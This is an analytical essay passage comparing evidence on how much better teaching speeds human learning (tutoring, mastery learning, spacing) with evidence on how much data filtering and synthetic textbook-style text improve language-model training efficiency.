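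One group learned in a conventional class of about 30. A second group had the same lessons with "mastery learning", in which pupils take a short test, get help with whatever they missed and then take a second, equivalent test. Each pupil in the third group had a tutor, sometimes shared with one or two others, and also took the repeated tests. The average pupil finished 1 standard deviation above the conventional class with mastery learning and 2 standard deviations above it with tutoring, which put the average tutored pupil ahead of 98 percent of the conventional class.

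In *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024), Paul von Hippel re-examined the two dissertations. He thought the experiments were small but well designed, and that the effect was real. But he attributed about half of it to the extra testing and feedback, because the mastery group gained 1.1 standard deviations without tutors. Anania's tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first in week one, and 30 points higher in week three, although Bloom had written that tutored pupils needed very little corrective work.

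The tests also covered only what was taught in the three weeks, on topics chosen because they were new to the pupils. Such tests produce large effects. A 1982 meta-analysis by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, which von Hippel cites, found that tutoring had an average effect of 0.84 on tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on broader standardised tests.

The right *g* for a three-week unit is therefore what the conventional class gained on the same test in those three weeks, so it is wrong to read a factor of 6 off the table above for *d* = 2. Pupils who start with no knowledge of the material can gain a lot. If the class gained 2 standard deviations, tutoring doubled the amount learned, and if it gained 1, tutoring tripled it.

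Some of that gain came from more time spent learning. According to Burke, retesting and feedback gave tutored pupils about an extra hour of instruction a week, or three hours in total. If the 11 periods lasted 50 minutes each, that added a third to their instruction time. Bloom also reports that pupils in the conventional class were actively working for 65 percent of the time, compared with over 90 percent for tutored pupils. Together, these figures mean tutored pupils spent about 1.8 times as long actively learning. If they learned twice as much overall, they learned barely more per active minute.

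### Later reviews of tutoring

No one since Bloom has found two sigma to be typical. Only two of the studies in Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring had an effect of 2, and VanLehn, as quoted by the blog Isegoria, thought they looked like outliers. One of them, by Anania, was among the six experiments behind Bloom's claim. VanLehn left out the other five because they did not involve one-to-one tutoring. The review's average effect for human tutors was 0.79 standard deviations, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

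The same review compared human tutors with tutoring software. Programs that check only the pupil's final answer had an average effect of 0.31, according to slides by VanLehn (2012), while programs that check every step of the solution reached 0.76, almost as much as human tutors. Programs that also ask pupils for the reasoning behind each step averaged only 0.40. A good part of a tutor's benefit therefore seems to come from prompt correction, which doesn't require an outstanding communicator.

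*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) found a median effect of 0.66 in 50 evaluations of tutoring software, but the effect again depended heavily on whether researchers used a local or a standardised test. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper) covered only school mathematics and found perhaps a small benefit.

Larger reviews of human tutoring find fairly similar average effects. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, pooled 96 randomised trials and found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, pooled 265 and found 0.42. They note that pupils in the last years of elementary school gain about 0.3 to 0.4 in reading each year, so for those pupils the average programme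 roughly doubles a year's progress. Most of their estimates, however, come from reading programmes for younger children. If the normal yearly gain, *g*, is 1, the same effect of 0.42 multiplies a year's progress by only 1.4.

The effects of tutoring shrink as programmes grow. Among large American programmes judged by standardised tests, Kraft and colleagues found effects of 0.21 standard deviations for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. *Tutoring effectiveness decreases as programs grow in size*, in CommonWealth Beacon, reports that a Nashville programme for nearly 7,000 pupils brought modest gains in reading and none in mathematics. This decline matters less for this estimate than for a school district, because big programmes give each pupil less tutoring and each tutor more pupils, and the question here is how well people can learn from excellent teaching,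 whatever it costs. Small trials come closer to testing that, but they may exaggerate the effect, because their pupils are often similar to one another and so the standard deviation is small.

One programme, Saga Education, does reach a factor of 3. Its tutors in Chicago high schools get 100 hours of training and teach two pupils at a time for 45 minutes a day. Education Next reports that this raised mathematics scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations, which doubled or tripled the pupils' annual gains. The multiplier is large, although the effect is moderate, because these pupils must normally have gained less than 0.2 standard deviations in a year. If they also had an ordinary mathematics lesson of the same length every day, an hour with a tutor raised their scores as much as one to two hours in class.

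Tutoring may also produce more learning per hour than class lessons. Education Week (2025) describes an intensive form with at least three sessions a week and about 50 hours over a semester. Suppose a pupil has 180 hours of reading lessons a year and gains 0.4 standard deviations from them. If 50 hours of tutoring add 0.42, an hour of tutoring produces as much gain as 3.8 hours of lessons. With the 0.16 found in the largest programmes, the figure falls to 1.4 hours. For a young child who gains 1 standard deviation a year from lessons, it is only 1.5 hours even with the 0.42. The lesson hours are invented and the trials varied in length, so this only illustrates that tutoring might, in the better cases, teach more than three times as much per hour as class teaching.

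### Studies that measured time directly

A few studies avoid the conversion by recording how long people took. At Carnegie Mellon University, Lovett and colleagues (2008) tested an online statistics course from the Open Learning Initiative, which gives students practice with immediate feedback. Students who combined it with fewer class meetings covered a full semester's material in half the time and did at least as well as students in the traditional course. They had volunteered for the accelerated version and may have been unusually keen. Bowen and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the same kind of course at six public university campuses. Students assigned to it got about the same results as those in the traditional course in a quarter less time, which means they learned about 1.3 times as fast.

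The Digital Tutor, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, trained Navy recruits to maintain computer networks. Its developers modelled it on expert human tutors. Fletcher and Morrison (2014) compared 12 graduates of its 16-week course to 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 working technicians with an average of about nine years' experience. The Digital Tutor's graduates did best at troubleshooting and on written tests.

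Dividing 35 weeks by 16 gives a factor of 2.2, and the true figure is higher because the graduates also knew more. Dividing the technicians' nine years on the job by 16 weeks would give almost 30, but much of that work taught them nothing new, so this factor would reflect how much of their experience was relevant as well as its quality. The estimate already counts relevance in a separate row. The result is also hard to generalise because each group had 12 people and DARPA built the programme for a single trade.

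The best-known trial of an AI tutor took place in a Harvard physics course. Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an active-learning class, with the order swapped between two groups. The median learning gain with the AI tutor was more than double the gain in class. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class, so the gain per minute was at least 2.4 times as large. The result is more impressive because the class was already better than a plain lecture. But the students took the test right after a single lesson, and it covered only that lesson. Ordinary tutoring also had its largest effects on tests of this kind.

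### Order, spacing and mixing

Teaching can also improve when the same material comes in a better order. Bloom describes an experiment by another of his students, Leyton, with high-school classes in second-year algebra and French. Teachers went through the previous year's final exam and picked out the questions that tested skills the new course would need. Two classes then spent three to four hours of the first week relearning the ones they lacked, while two others spent the time on a general review.

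Two weeks into the course, the classes that had filled gaps in their prerequisites were 0.7 standard deviations ahead of the others. Leyton put the average effect of this preparation at about 0.6. Since the other classes spent the same amount of time, the gain came from choosing what to review. The study covered only four classes and came from the same research group as the two sigma result, but it is some of the clearest evidence that prerequisites matter.

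Spacing means spreading repeated study of something over time instead of doing it all at once. Cepeda and colleagues (2006) pooled experiments on learning verbal material and found that people later recalled about 47 percent after spaced study and 37 percent after the same study in one block. Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problem, so that learners must work out which method each one needs. In a trial with 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes, Rohrer and colleagues (2020) found that pupils who had practised this way scored 61 percent on a surprise test a month later, compared with 38 percent for pupils who had mostly practised one kind of problem at a time.

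These gains multiply test scores by about 1.3 and 1.6. They don't measure how much faster pupils learned, because a pupil might need much more than 1.6 times as much practice to rise from 38 to 61 percent. Spacing and mixing topics may also add little to AI training, because developers commonly shuffle training datasets at random, which already does both.

### Material, feedback and attention

Tutoring changes many things at once, and only some of them correspond to better data. Nickow and colleagues list extra teaching time, content fitted to the pupil's level, faster feedback, closer attention and the personal relationship with the tutor as possible causes of its benefits. An AI developer can put clearer text in a dataset, but a language model wouldn't benefit from encouragement or help with concentrating.

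*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) came close to isolating the effect of the material. In seven experiments on physics, some students discussed problems with a human or computer tutor, while others studied texts with the same content. Dialogue had a large advantage when beginners studied material written for students who had already taken college physics, but it was not reliably better when the material suited the students' level.

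Earlier studies showed a similar pattern. Tutoring usually beat reading or listening alone, but usually did not beat reading combined with solving problems or answering questions. In one study, Craig and colleagues inserted probing questions into a recorded lecture, and students learned more from it than from a tutor. A well-written text at the right level, with exercises, may therefore provide much of the benefit of a personal tutor. This supports the idea that material can teach well by itself, but it also suggests that an ordinary good textbook already provides most of the benefit.

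Direct tests of better teaching material give mixed results. Bloom found that improved textbooks did little to raise achievement unless teachers also received a lot of training, and he lists an average effect of 0.3 for new science and mathematics curricula. Short introductions that relate a new topic to what pupils already know had an effect of about 0.2. Direct Instruction, which uses scripted and carefully sequenced lessons, does better. A review on the blog Nintil cites a large meta-analysis that found effects above 0.5 when teachers combined Direct Instruction with mastery learning. With a *g* of 0.4, effects of 0.3 and 0.5 correspond to factors of 1.75 and 2.25.

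The experiment closest to Forethought's outstanding communicator is probably one by Nordin, also a student of Bloom's. He coached teachers to explain more clearly and involve more of the class, and their pupils finished 1.5 standard deviations above the comparison classes. But the pupils also spent 75 percent of the time actively learning instead of 57, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the explanations. Most attempts to improve teaching achieve far less. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft) reports that 36 percent of effects on standardised tests in randomised trials were below 0.05 standard deviations.

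### Is a factor of 3 within reach?

In studies that recorded time, better teaching cut learning time by a factor of 1.3 to about 2.4. The average result from tutoring trials converts to a factor of 1.4 to 2. A range of 1.3 to 2.5 seems fair for good teaching compared with ordinary teaching, which is below the estimate's lower bound of 3. The cases at or above 3 depend on a narrow test, a very slow baseline or a favourable way of counting hours. All these figures include the effects of feedback, attention or practice, so the gain from better material alone must be smaller.

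A factor of 300 is much larger. It would compress 12 years of schooling, at 180 days a year, into about seven school days.

The figures also may not apply to the person in the estimate, an expert in machine learning. Bloom observed that about 20 percent of pupils in conventional classes did as well as the tutored ones, and thought that tutoring would probably not have helped them. Future experts presumably come from that group. But a test with fixed content can't measure how much further the best pupils could have gone. Von Hippel's father had a tutor for an hour a day over seven weeks in second grade, then was taught nothing new in third grade and coasted through the fourth and fifth. He later won a Rhodes scholarship, so he was hardly typical, but his story suggests that able children lose a lot of time because classes move too slowly for them.

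Defenders of the estimate can reply that human teachers work under limits that AI developers could escape. A teacher with 30 pupils has little idea what each has understood, and even a tutor has to guess from a few answers. Developers can test a model on thousands of questions at any point in training. They can also train two copies of the model on different lessons and keep the better one, which no teacher can do with a child. A lesson that takes a year to perfect would be too expensive for one pupil but could be worthwhile for a model that millions of people will use.

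This reply is strongest where ordinary material is badly matched to the learner, since that is where VanLehn and colleagues found the large benefits of dialogue. It is weaker where the material already fits. The comparison with people also gives a reason to expect smaller gains for models, because much of what good teachers do is keep pupils working, and a model gains nothing from that.

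## Filtering and mixing web text

AI developers can prepare training material far more thoroughly than a teacher can prepare a lesson. They can filter trillions of words before training and discard nine tenths of them. Many experiments have measured how much this helps, but nearly all use web text as the baseline rather than human education.

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Commercial developers mostly keep their cleaning methods secret, but two projects described theirs in detail. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, turned 96 snapshots into the FineWeb dataset. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, set up a contest in which entrants select text from a shared pool of 240 trillion tokens and train models on their selection with a fixed recipe. Both teams tested individual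 cleaning steps by training models that differed only in their data.

### From web pages to clean text

The first step is to extract readable text from the code of each page. Common Crawl supplies a text version, but it contains many menus and other boilerplate. Both teams got better models by extracting the text again with stricter software. Li and colleagues scored their models on 22 core tasks, from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). For models with 1.4 billion parameters, better extraction raised the average score from 20.7 to 24.1.

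Simple filters then remove the most obvious junk. Penedo and colleagues blocked known adult sites, kept only pages that a language detector classed as English, and dropped very repetitive text.

The web also contains many copies. To find them, the FineWeb team used MinHash, which turns the five-word sequences in each document into a set of short numerical fingerprints. Documents that share enough fingerprints are probably near-copies, and the software keeps one from each group. The team set it to catch documents that were at least 75 percent alike.

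When the team removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion of 36 trillion tokens survived, and models trained on them were hardly better than models trained on the data with duplicates. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived removal across snapshots was worse than the nine tenths removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Presumably good pages stay online for years and turn up in many snapshots, while junk often appears once.

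To find the next set of rules, the team compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same snapshot and looked for values typical of the worse one. One rule drops a page if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. The three best rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens in a test snapshot and raised the average score by about 1 percent.

| Step in building FineWeb | What it removes | Tokens left |
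|---|---|---|
| Basic filters | Adult sites, other languages, very repetitive text | 36 trillion |
| Duplicate removal within snapshots | Near-copies of the same page | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | Pages with little punctuation, repeated lines or mostly short lines | 15 trillion |
| Educational classifier (for FineWeb-Edu) | Pages with a low educational score | 1.3 trillion |

### Scoring documents

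Rules can filter out a page of keywords, but they miss a fluent page that says nothing useful. To catch such pages, developers train a classifier, a small model that learns to tell a set of good examples from random web pages. They then score every document in the collection by how much it resembles the good examples and keep the top-scoring fraction.

Li and colleagues compared seven ways of scoring documents. Without any of them, their 1.4-billion-parameter models scored 27.5 on the core tasks. Keeping the pages ranked highest by links from other pages lowered the score to 26.1, while asking a language model whether each document was helpful raised it to 28.6. The best method, which raised the score to 30.2, was also one of the simplest. It used fastText, a classifier based on words and short sequences of words.

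The choice of good examples mattered more than the type of classifier. Models with 6.9 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Keeping the top 10 percent of documents worked better than keeping 15 or 20 percent. Human judgments of quality did little to help identify good training data.

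FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, uses a language model's ratings instead. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on grade-school and middle-school material. They then trained a model that needs much less compute to predict the ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. The scoring took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Li and colleagues' largest contest runs, with 276 billion tokens each, took 7,300 hours. Scoring therefore takes little compute compared with a large training run, and developers can reuse the result.

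In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested candidate text before using it as good examples for the classifier. They took a model that had nearly finished training and made the candidate text 30 percent of its remaining training data. If the model's scores improved, they used the text. Each test took about 110 hours of chip time, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch. Filtering FineWeb this way left about 1 trillion English tokens.

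Retraining the classifier on its own selections helped in the first round, but later rounds had no effect or made the language models worse. Keeping only documents that several classifiers agreed on helped consistently. These results suggest that selection can still be improved, but that a classifier can't keep improving just by learning from its own choices.

Classifiers also make systematic mistakes. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that they may discard good text written in dialect or colloquial language. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports Gao's (2021) finding that aggressive filtering can make models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the classifier's target is a poor stand-in for what the model needs to learn.

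### Choosing the proportions

Developers often add books, encyclopedias, research papers and code to web text, and must decide how much of each to use. Li and colleagues tested a common recipe of 67 percent web text and 33 percent from these other sources. Adding the other sources raised the core score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, an older and less thoroughly filtered dataset, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text was DCLM-Baseline, the team's own filtered dataset. Reputable sources can therefore be worse than well-chosen web pages, at least for these tests.

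The tests contain little programming or advanced mathematics, and models trained on DCLM-Baseline were weaker at both. For their final model, the team added datasets of code and mathematics and made mathematics 30 percent of the mixture near the end of training. The best mixture depends on which skills the developer wants.

### How much computation filtering saves

*DataComp-LM* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less computation. The model scored 64 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, compared with Llama's 66 percent.

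This comparison probably overstates the effect of the data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, while Li and colleagues used fewer than 400. Li and colleagues treat about 20 as close to optimal for a given amount of computation. Far beyond that ratio, extra tokens add little to the score, so a model trained with much less computation can score nearly as well. The two models also differ in ways other than their data.

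FineWeb-Edu gives a cleaner comparison, because Penedo and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It took 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next best dataset, to reach a similar score, a multiplier of roughly 8. But guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so both scores were only about 9 points better than chance.

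The controlled tests in *DataComp-LM* allow a rough estimate of how much extra computation would match the gain from each data-processing step. Models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset cleaned with rules, gained 11.8 points on the core tasks when computation rose 24-fold, or about 8.6 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the 3.4 points from better text extraction match the gain from 2.5 times as much computation, and the 2.7 points from the best classifier match the gain from twice as much.

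*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured compute multipliers directly, at budgets from 1e19 to 1e22 FLOP. Its method selects web documents that resemble the benchmarks. On a collection built with RefinedWeb's approach, the method had a multiplier of 4.7 over the collection without further filtering and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline. Together, these figures imply a multiplier of about 2.6 for DCLM-Baseline over the collection without further filtering, close to the rough factor of 2 for the classifier alone. On a second collection, the method's multiplier over no filtering was again 4.7.

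After rules have cleaned the web text, careful selection seems to improve learning efficiency by a factor of about 2 to 5. The factor is larger if the starting text was badly extracted or if the chosen test suits the filter.

### An experiment that separates data from models

These studies don't compare the gains from better data with the gains from better model designs. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment that tested both. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of training text and one public model recipe, which covers the network design and training procedure. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb.

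OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, has only about 9 billion tokens, all from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb uses a classifier to select text from a much larger part of the web.

Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five budgets between 1e17 and 1e19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes, since a larger model trains on fewer tokens for the same computation, and used the best size for each combination. They scored the models with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Comparing loss, the usual measure of training progress, would have been unfair because the models had trained on different kinds of text.

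The multiplier is the 2019 baseline's compute budget divided by the smallest budget at which the improved version's curve reached the same score. At a baseline budget of 1e19 FLOP, the 2025 data had a multiplier of 12.0, so it needed only about 8.3e17 FLOP to match the 2019 data. The 2025 model recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. Over six years, that is an average factor of 1.51 per year for data and 1.24 for models.

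Patel and Han also trained every recipe on every collection at 3.16e18 FLOP, which gave 49 scores. A formula in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. They concluded that the gains from better recipes and better collections are mostly independent.

Measured in compute, however, the gains from better data and a better recipe overlap a lot. If they were independent here too, the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data would have a compute multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. If all these figures start from the same 2019 baseline, better data multiplied compute efficiency by 12 with the old recipe but only by about 4 with the new one.

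Two improvements can add in points even when their computation multipliers don't multiply. Suppose a better recipe always adds 3 points, and the score rises by 5 points per OOM of computation on old data but by 15 on new data. The recipe then matches the gain from 4 times as much computation on old data, but only 1.6 times as much on new data. It is unclear whether this explains Patel and Han's result, but the overlap is a reason for caution about Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which multiplies the gain from better data by the gain from better algorithms. The overlap also fits the worry that better data helps weak learners more than strong ones.

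The experiment is small. At about 20 tokens per parameter, 1e19 FLOP trains a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Forethought estimates that the first AI to automate research would use a billion times as much computation. Patel and Han themselves suspect that large models need less filtering. At this scale, OpenWebText also has enough text to train the model without repeating any, so the result leaves out one of the main advantages of newer collections, their much larger size.

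Some of the points are uncertain. The multipliers for the GPT-NeoX recipe and for the Pile, a collection from 22 sources, rely on extrapolation. Each combination in the grid had only one training run, and choosing a different representative for each year would change the figures.

The choice of test matters even more. The Pile did much worse than the older and simpler OpenWebText. The Pile contains patents, legal opinions, program code and parliamentary debates, which may do little to help a model answer easy multiple-choice questions in English. It could have beaten OpenWebText on a test of programming or legal knowledge.

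However, the figure of 12 may understate what developers have gained from data since 2019. The experiment did not include synthetic data or material written by paid experts, both of which AI companies now use heavily. It mostly compared selections from Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can yield only limited gains.

### How much of software progress is data?

Beren Millidge had proposed a very similar experiment in August 2025. He suggested training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on datasets from both years, and said he would bet that the datasets were the main source of progress. As his best example, he compared two model families, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considered their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better, and he credited almost all of the difference to its data.

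Millidge acknowledged that he was relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. In his example, Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better targeted. Training on more data takes more computation, so only part of the improvement counts as learning efficiency.

Anson Ho considered this argument in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI on software progress. His best guess is that software progress reduces the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 10 each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho doubts that the differences between their designs could explain such a large gain. Better data is one possible explanation, and algorithms that become more valuable at larger scale are another.

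He thinks data explains recent progress better, because abilities have kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computation. But some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress. If much of the gain came from such data, excluding it should have lowered the measured rate.

Patel and Han's figures suggest that filtering alone can't close the gap either. A factor of 12 is just over one order of magnitude, while a factor of a million is six. The comparison is loose because Ho's rate includes progress after the initial training and applies to much larger models. Still, if data explains most of a million-fold gain, most of its contribution must come from something other than selecting web pages, or from effects that don't appear in small models.

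Another breakdown of the gains also attributes a moderate share to filtering. *Nanochat*, a small public project, matches GPT-2 on the core tasks from *DataComp-LM* for about $73, while GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000 to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tentatively splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data, in this case FineWeb-Edu. The factor of 8 is a guess chosen to bring the total to 600, and the author claims no expertise in the subject, but it is close to the other results.

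In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate, also by Ho and colleagues, that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The original version of the paper attributed a factor of 6,930 to specific algorithmic changes, leaving a factor of about 3 unexplained. Some readers took this as the most that data could have contributed in those 11 years.

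A revised version, which cites Patel and Han, accounts for only a factor of 3,360 and leaves a gap of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues list better data as one possible explanation for the gap, along with uncertainty in their own extrapolation and a long tail of smaller innovations. The uncertainty in the extrapolation is large. Changing one key difference between the old and new designs by 25 percent in either direction, with performance fixed at 1e16 FLOP, moves the explained factor to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The low figure would leave a gap of 45, while the high figure would exceed the total progress to be explained.

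They ran no experiments on datasets. From other studies, they estimate that better data contributed a factor of at most about 3, but they consider this estimate too uncertain to include in the total. They also found that combining algorithmic improvements gave a multiplier of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. The gains from different algorithms therefore overlap, as Patel and Han found for data and models.

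### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

The gap can't serve as a limit on data, mainly because both the 22,000 figure and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are based on loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, averaged over a sample of text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale, and lower is better for both. A change in the training data can raise a model's loss on one sample while improving its answers to exam questions.

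Suppose, for example, that clear explanations make up 5 percent of the tokens in a sample of web text, and the rest is material such as advertisements, gossip and product listings. A model trained on ordinary web text has a loss of 2.5 on the explanations and 3.0 on the rest, for an average of about 2.98. Training on filtered data instead lowers the loss on the explanations to 2.2 but raises it to 3.05 on the rest, because the model has seen less of that text. The average rises to about 3.01, so the filtered model is slightly worse by overall loss, although it is much better on the explanations, which are the part an exam would test.

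Penedo and colleagues observed this with real models. The model trained on FineWeb had lower perplexity on broad collections of web text and on Reddit and Twitter posts. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu generally did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. It also scored higher on MMLU (37 percent versus 33 percent) and on ARC, a test of school science (57 percent versus 46 percent).

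A better algorithm usually helps a model predict all kinds of text, so much of its benefit shows up as lower loss. Better data mostly shifts what the model learns from some kinds of text to others. Studies based on loss therefore tend to miss gains from data, while studies based on benchmarks count them in full if the shift is towards what the benchmark tests. Patel and Han's figure of 12 and the small gap left by Gundlach and colleagues can therefore both be right.

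Davidson and Houlden's estimate is about what an AI can do, so benchmarks are a more relevant measure. But the estimate then depends on whether the benchmarks measure the right abilities.

### Quality or resemblance to the test?

A fair objection is that much of what researchers call quality is resemblance to the test. The best classifier in *DataComp-LM* favoured text that resembled questions with helpful answers, and most of the tests consist of questions. FineWeb-Edu selects for school subjects, and models trained on it improve most on school-style exams. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) questions whether classifier scores match any intuitive idea of quality. It finds that the method in effect filters the good examples too, by giving more weight to those least like ordinary web pages.

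The strongest support for the objection comes from selecting documents that resemble benchmarks. This method beat the general-purpose filters. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a model trained on documents selected for a single benchmark did best on that benchmark but often got worse at others. If the selected text were simply better, it should have helped with most benchmarks.

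Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. After 380 billion tokens, training on ordinary FineWeb gave higher scores than training on FineWeb-Edu on several tests of common sense, including HellaSwag. FineWeb-Edu had led on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens. Training on educational pages seems to leave a model with less of the everyday knowledge found on other pages.

The gains don't seem to come from models memorising test questions that were in the training data. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, removed the matches and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent, and the HellaSwag score also rose slightly. Selecting documents for many benchmarks at once improved results on 9 of 10 core tasks, so a model can get better at several things together despite some trade-offs.

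Millidge replies that developers should want training data to resemble the test, provided the test measures something useful. Llama 2 can probably answer more questions than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam, but nobody needs a model for that. On this view, data quality is just how well the data fits the tasks people care about.

That is a good defence of filtering, but it changes which part of the estimate the results support. Davidson and Houlden count relevance and quality separately. Replacing travel and entertainment pages with school subjects, as FineWeb-Edu does, mostly improves relevance, while replacing a confused explanation of fractions with a clear one improves quality. The multipliers from filtering combine both gains in unknown proportions. Using a factor of 12 to support the quality range of 3 to 300, and then multiplying by 3 to 10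 for relevance, would therefore count the relevance gain twice.

School tests also measure little of what an AI researcher does, such as choosing experiments and noticing surprising results. The public experiments don't show whether filters are more or less effective for such skills. They may be less effective because the web contains few complete records of how experts do this work, or more effective because the few useful documents are hard to find among everything else.

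Comparing the filtered text with human education reduces the gain further. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects pages suitable for grade school and middle school, which is roughly what pupils already get from their textbooks. If textbooks are as good as those pages, filtering only makes the model's training data as good as a pupil's, and none of the multiplier counts as a gain in quality over human education.

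Filtering also reduces the amount of text available for training. The educational classifier kept about 9 percent of FineWeb, and a filter that kept only the best 0.1 percent would leave 15 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 750 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A developer who wants to train a large model only on text of that quality has to reuse the same text many times or produce more.

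## Textbook-style and rewritten training text

A developer who runs short of good web pages can have a language model write more text, known as synthetic data. The model may write something new in the style of a textbook or rewrite an existing page more clearly. Synthetic data can include explanations that nobody has published, so it comes closer than filtering existing pages to the purpose-made lessons that Davidson and Houlden have in mind.

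### Why such text might teach more per token

The idea became popular with a Microsoft project on program code, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The team read random samples of public code and found them poor material for learning to code. Many snippets depended on files that the reader couldn't see. Others only set parameters or laid out buttons, and those with real logic often buried it in long, badly documented functions. The team guessed that a model would learn more from text that, like a good textbook, is clear, self-contained, instructive and balanced across topics.

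*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument based on how language models learn. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, even though it took a page of work to find. A model learning to predict the next token then has to guess the answer before it has seen any reasoning. A solution written by a language model avoids this, because the model that wrote it also had to produce each token from the ones before.

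The other reason is style. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model may assign it a low probability in a chat with a user. Rewriting the fact as a chat answer makes it easier for the model to use there.

Only some of these changes would give an AI an advantage over people. Adding missing context and making buried logic explicit would, because students struggle with those problems too. Putting the steps before the answer would mostly remove a disadvantage that models have and people don't, since a student who sees the answer first can read on and come back to it.

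### From TinyStories to phi-4

In *TinyStories* (2023), an early demonstration of this approach, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical 3- or 4-year-old understands, then trained very small models on the stories. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote fluent stories several paragraphs long, with almost perfect grammar. Web-trained models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, can rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. A model that needs only a small child's vocabulary has far less to learn, so much of the gain probably comes from narrowing the task, which is relevance more than quality in the estimate's terms.

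Gunasekar and colleagues then applied the approach to Python programming. Their model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from three sources:

- about 6 billion tokens of public code, which a classifier selected from more than 35 billion using GPT-4's ratings of educational value
- under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5
- about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also by GPT-3.5

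To keep GPT-3.5 from repeating itself, the team varied the textbooks' topics and intended readers, and the function names in the exercises. The model trained on the code and textbooks for about eight passes, or 51 billion tokens in total, and then on the exercises.

The main test was HumanEval, 164 problems in which the model completes a short Python function from a description. The team also trained a smaller version with 350 million parameters, and its scores show how much each source added.

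| Training text for the smaller model | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered public code | 12.2% |
| Filtered code | 17.7% |
| Filtered code and synthetic textbooks | 20.1% |
| The same, followed by the exercises | 45% |

The textbooks in the paper's title added only 2.4 points, while the exercises added about 25. In the full-sized model, the exercises raised the score from 29 to 50.6 percent. This fits the finding that human students learn about as much from reading and doing exercises as from a tutor. The gain could also be less impressive than it looks, because the exercises have the same format as the test.

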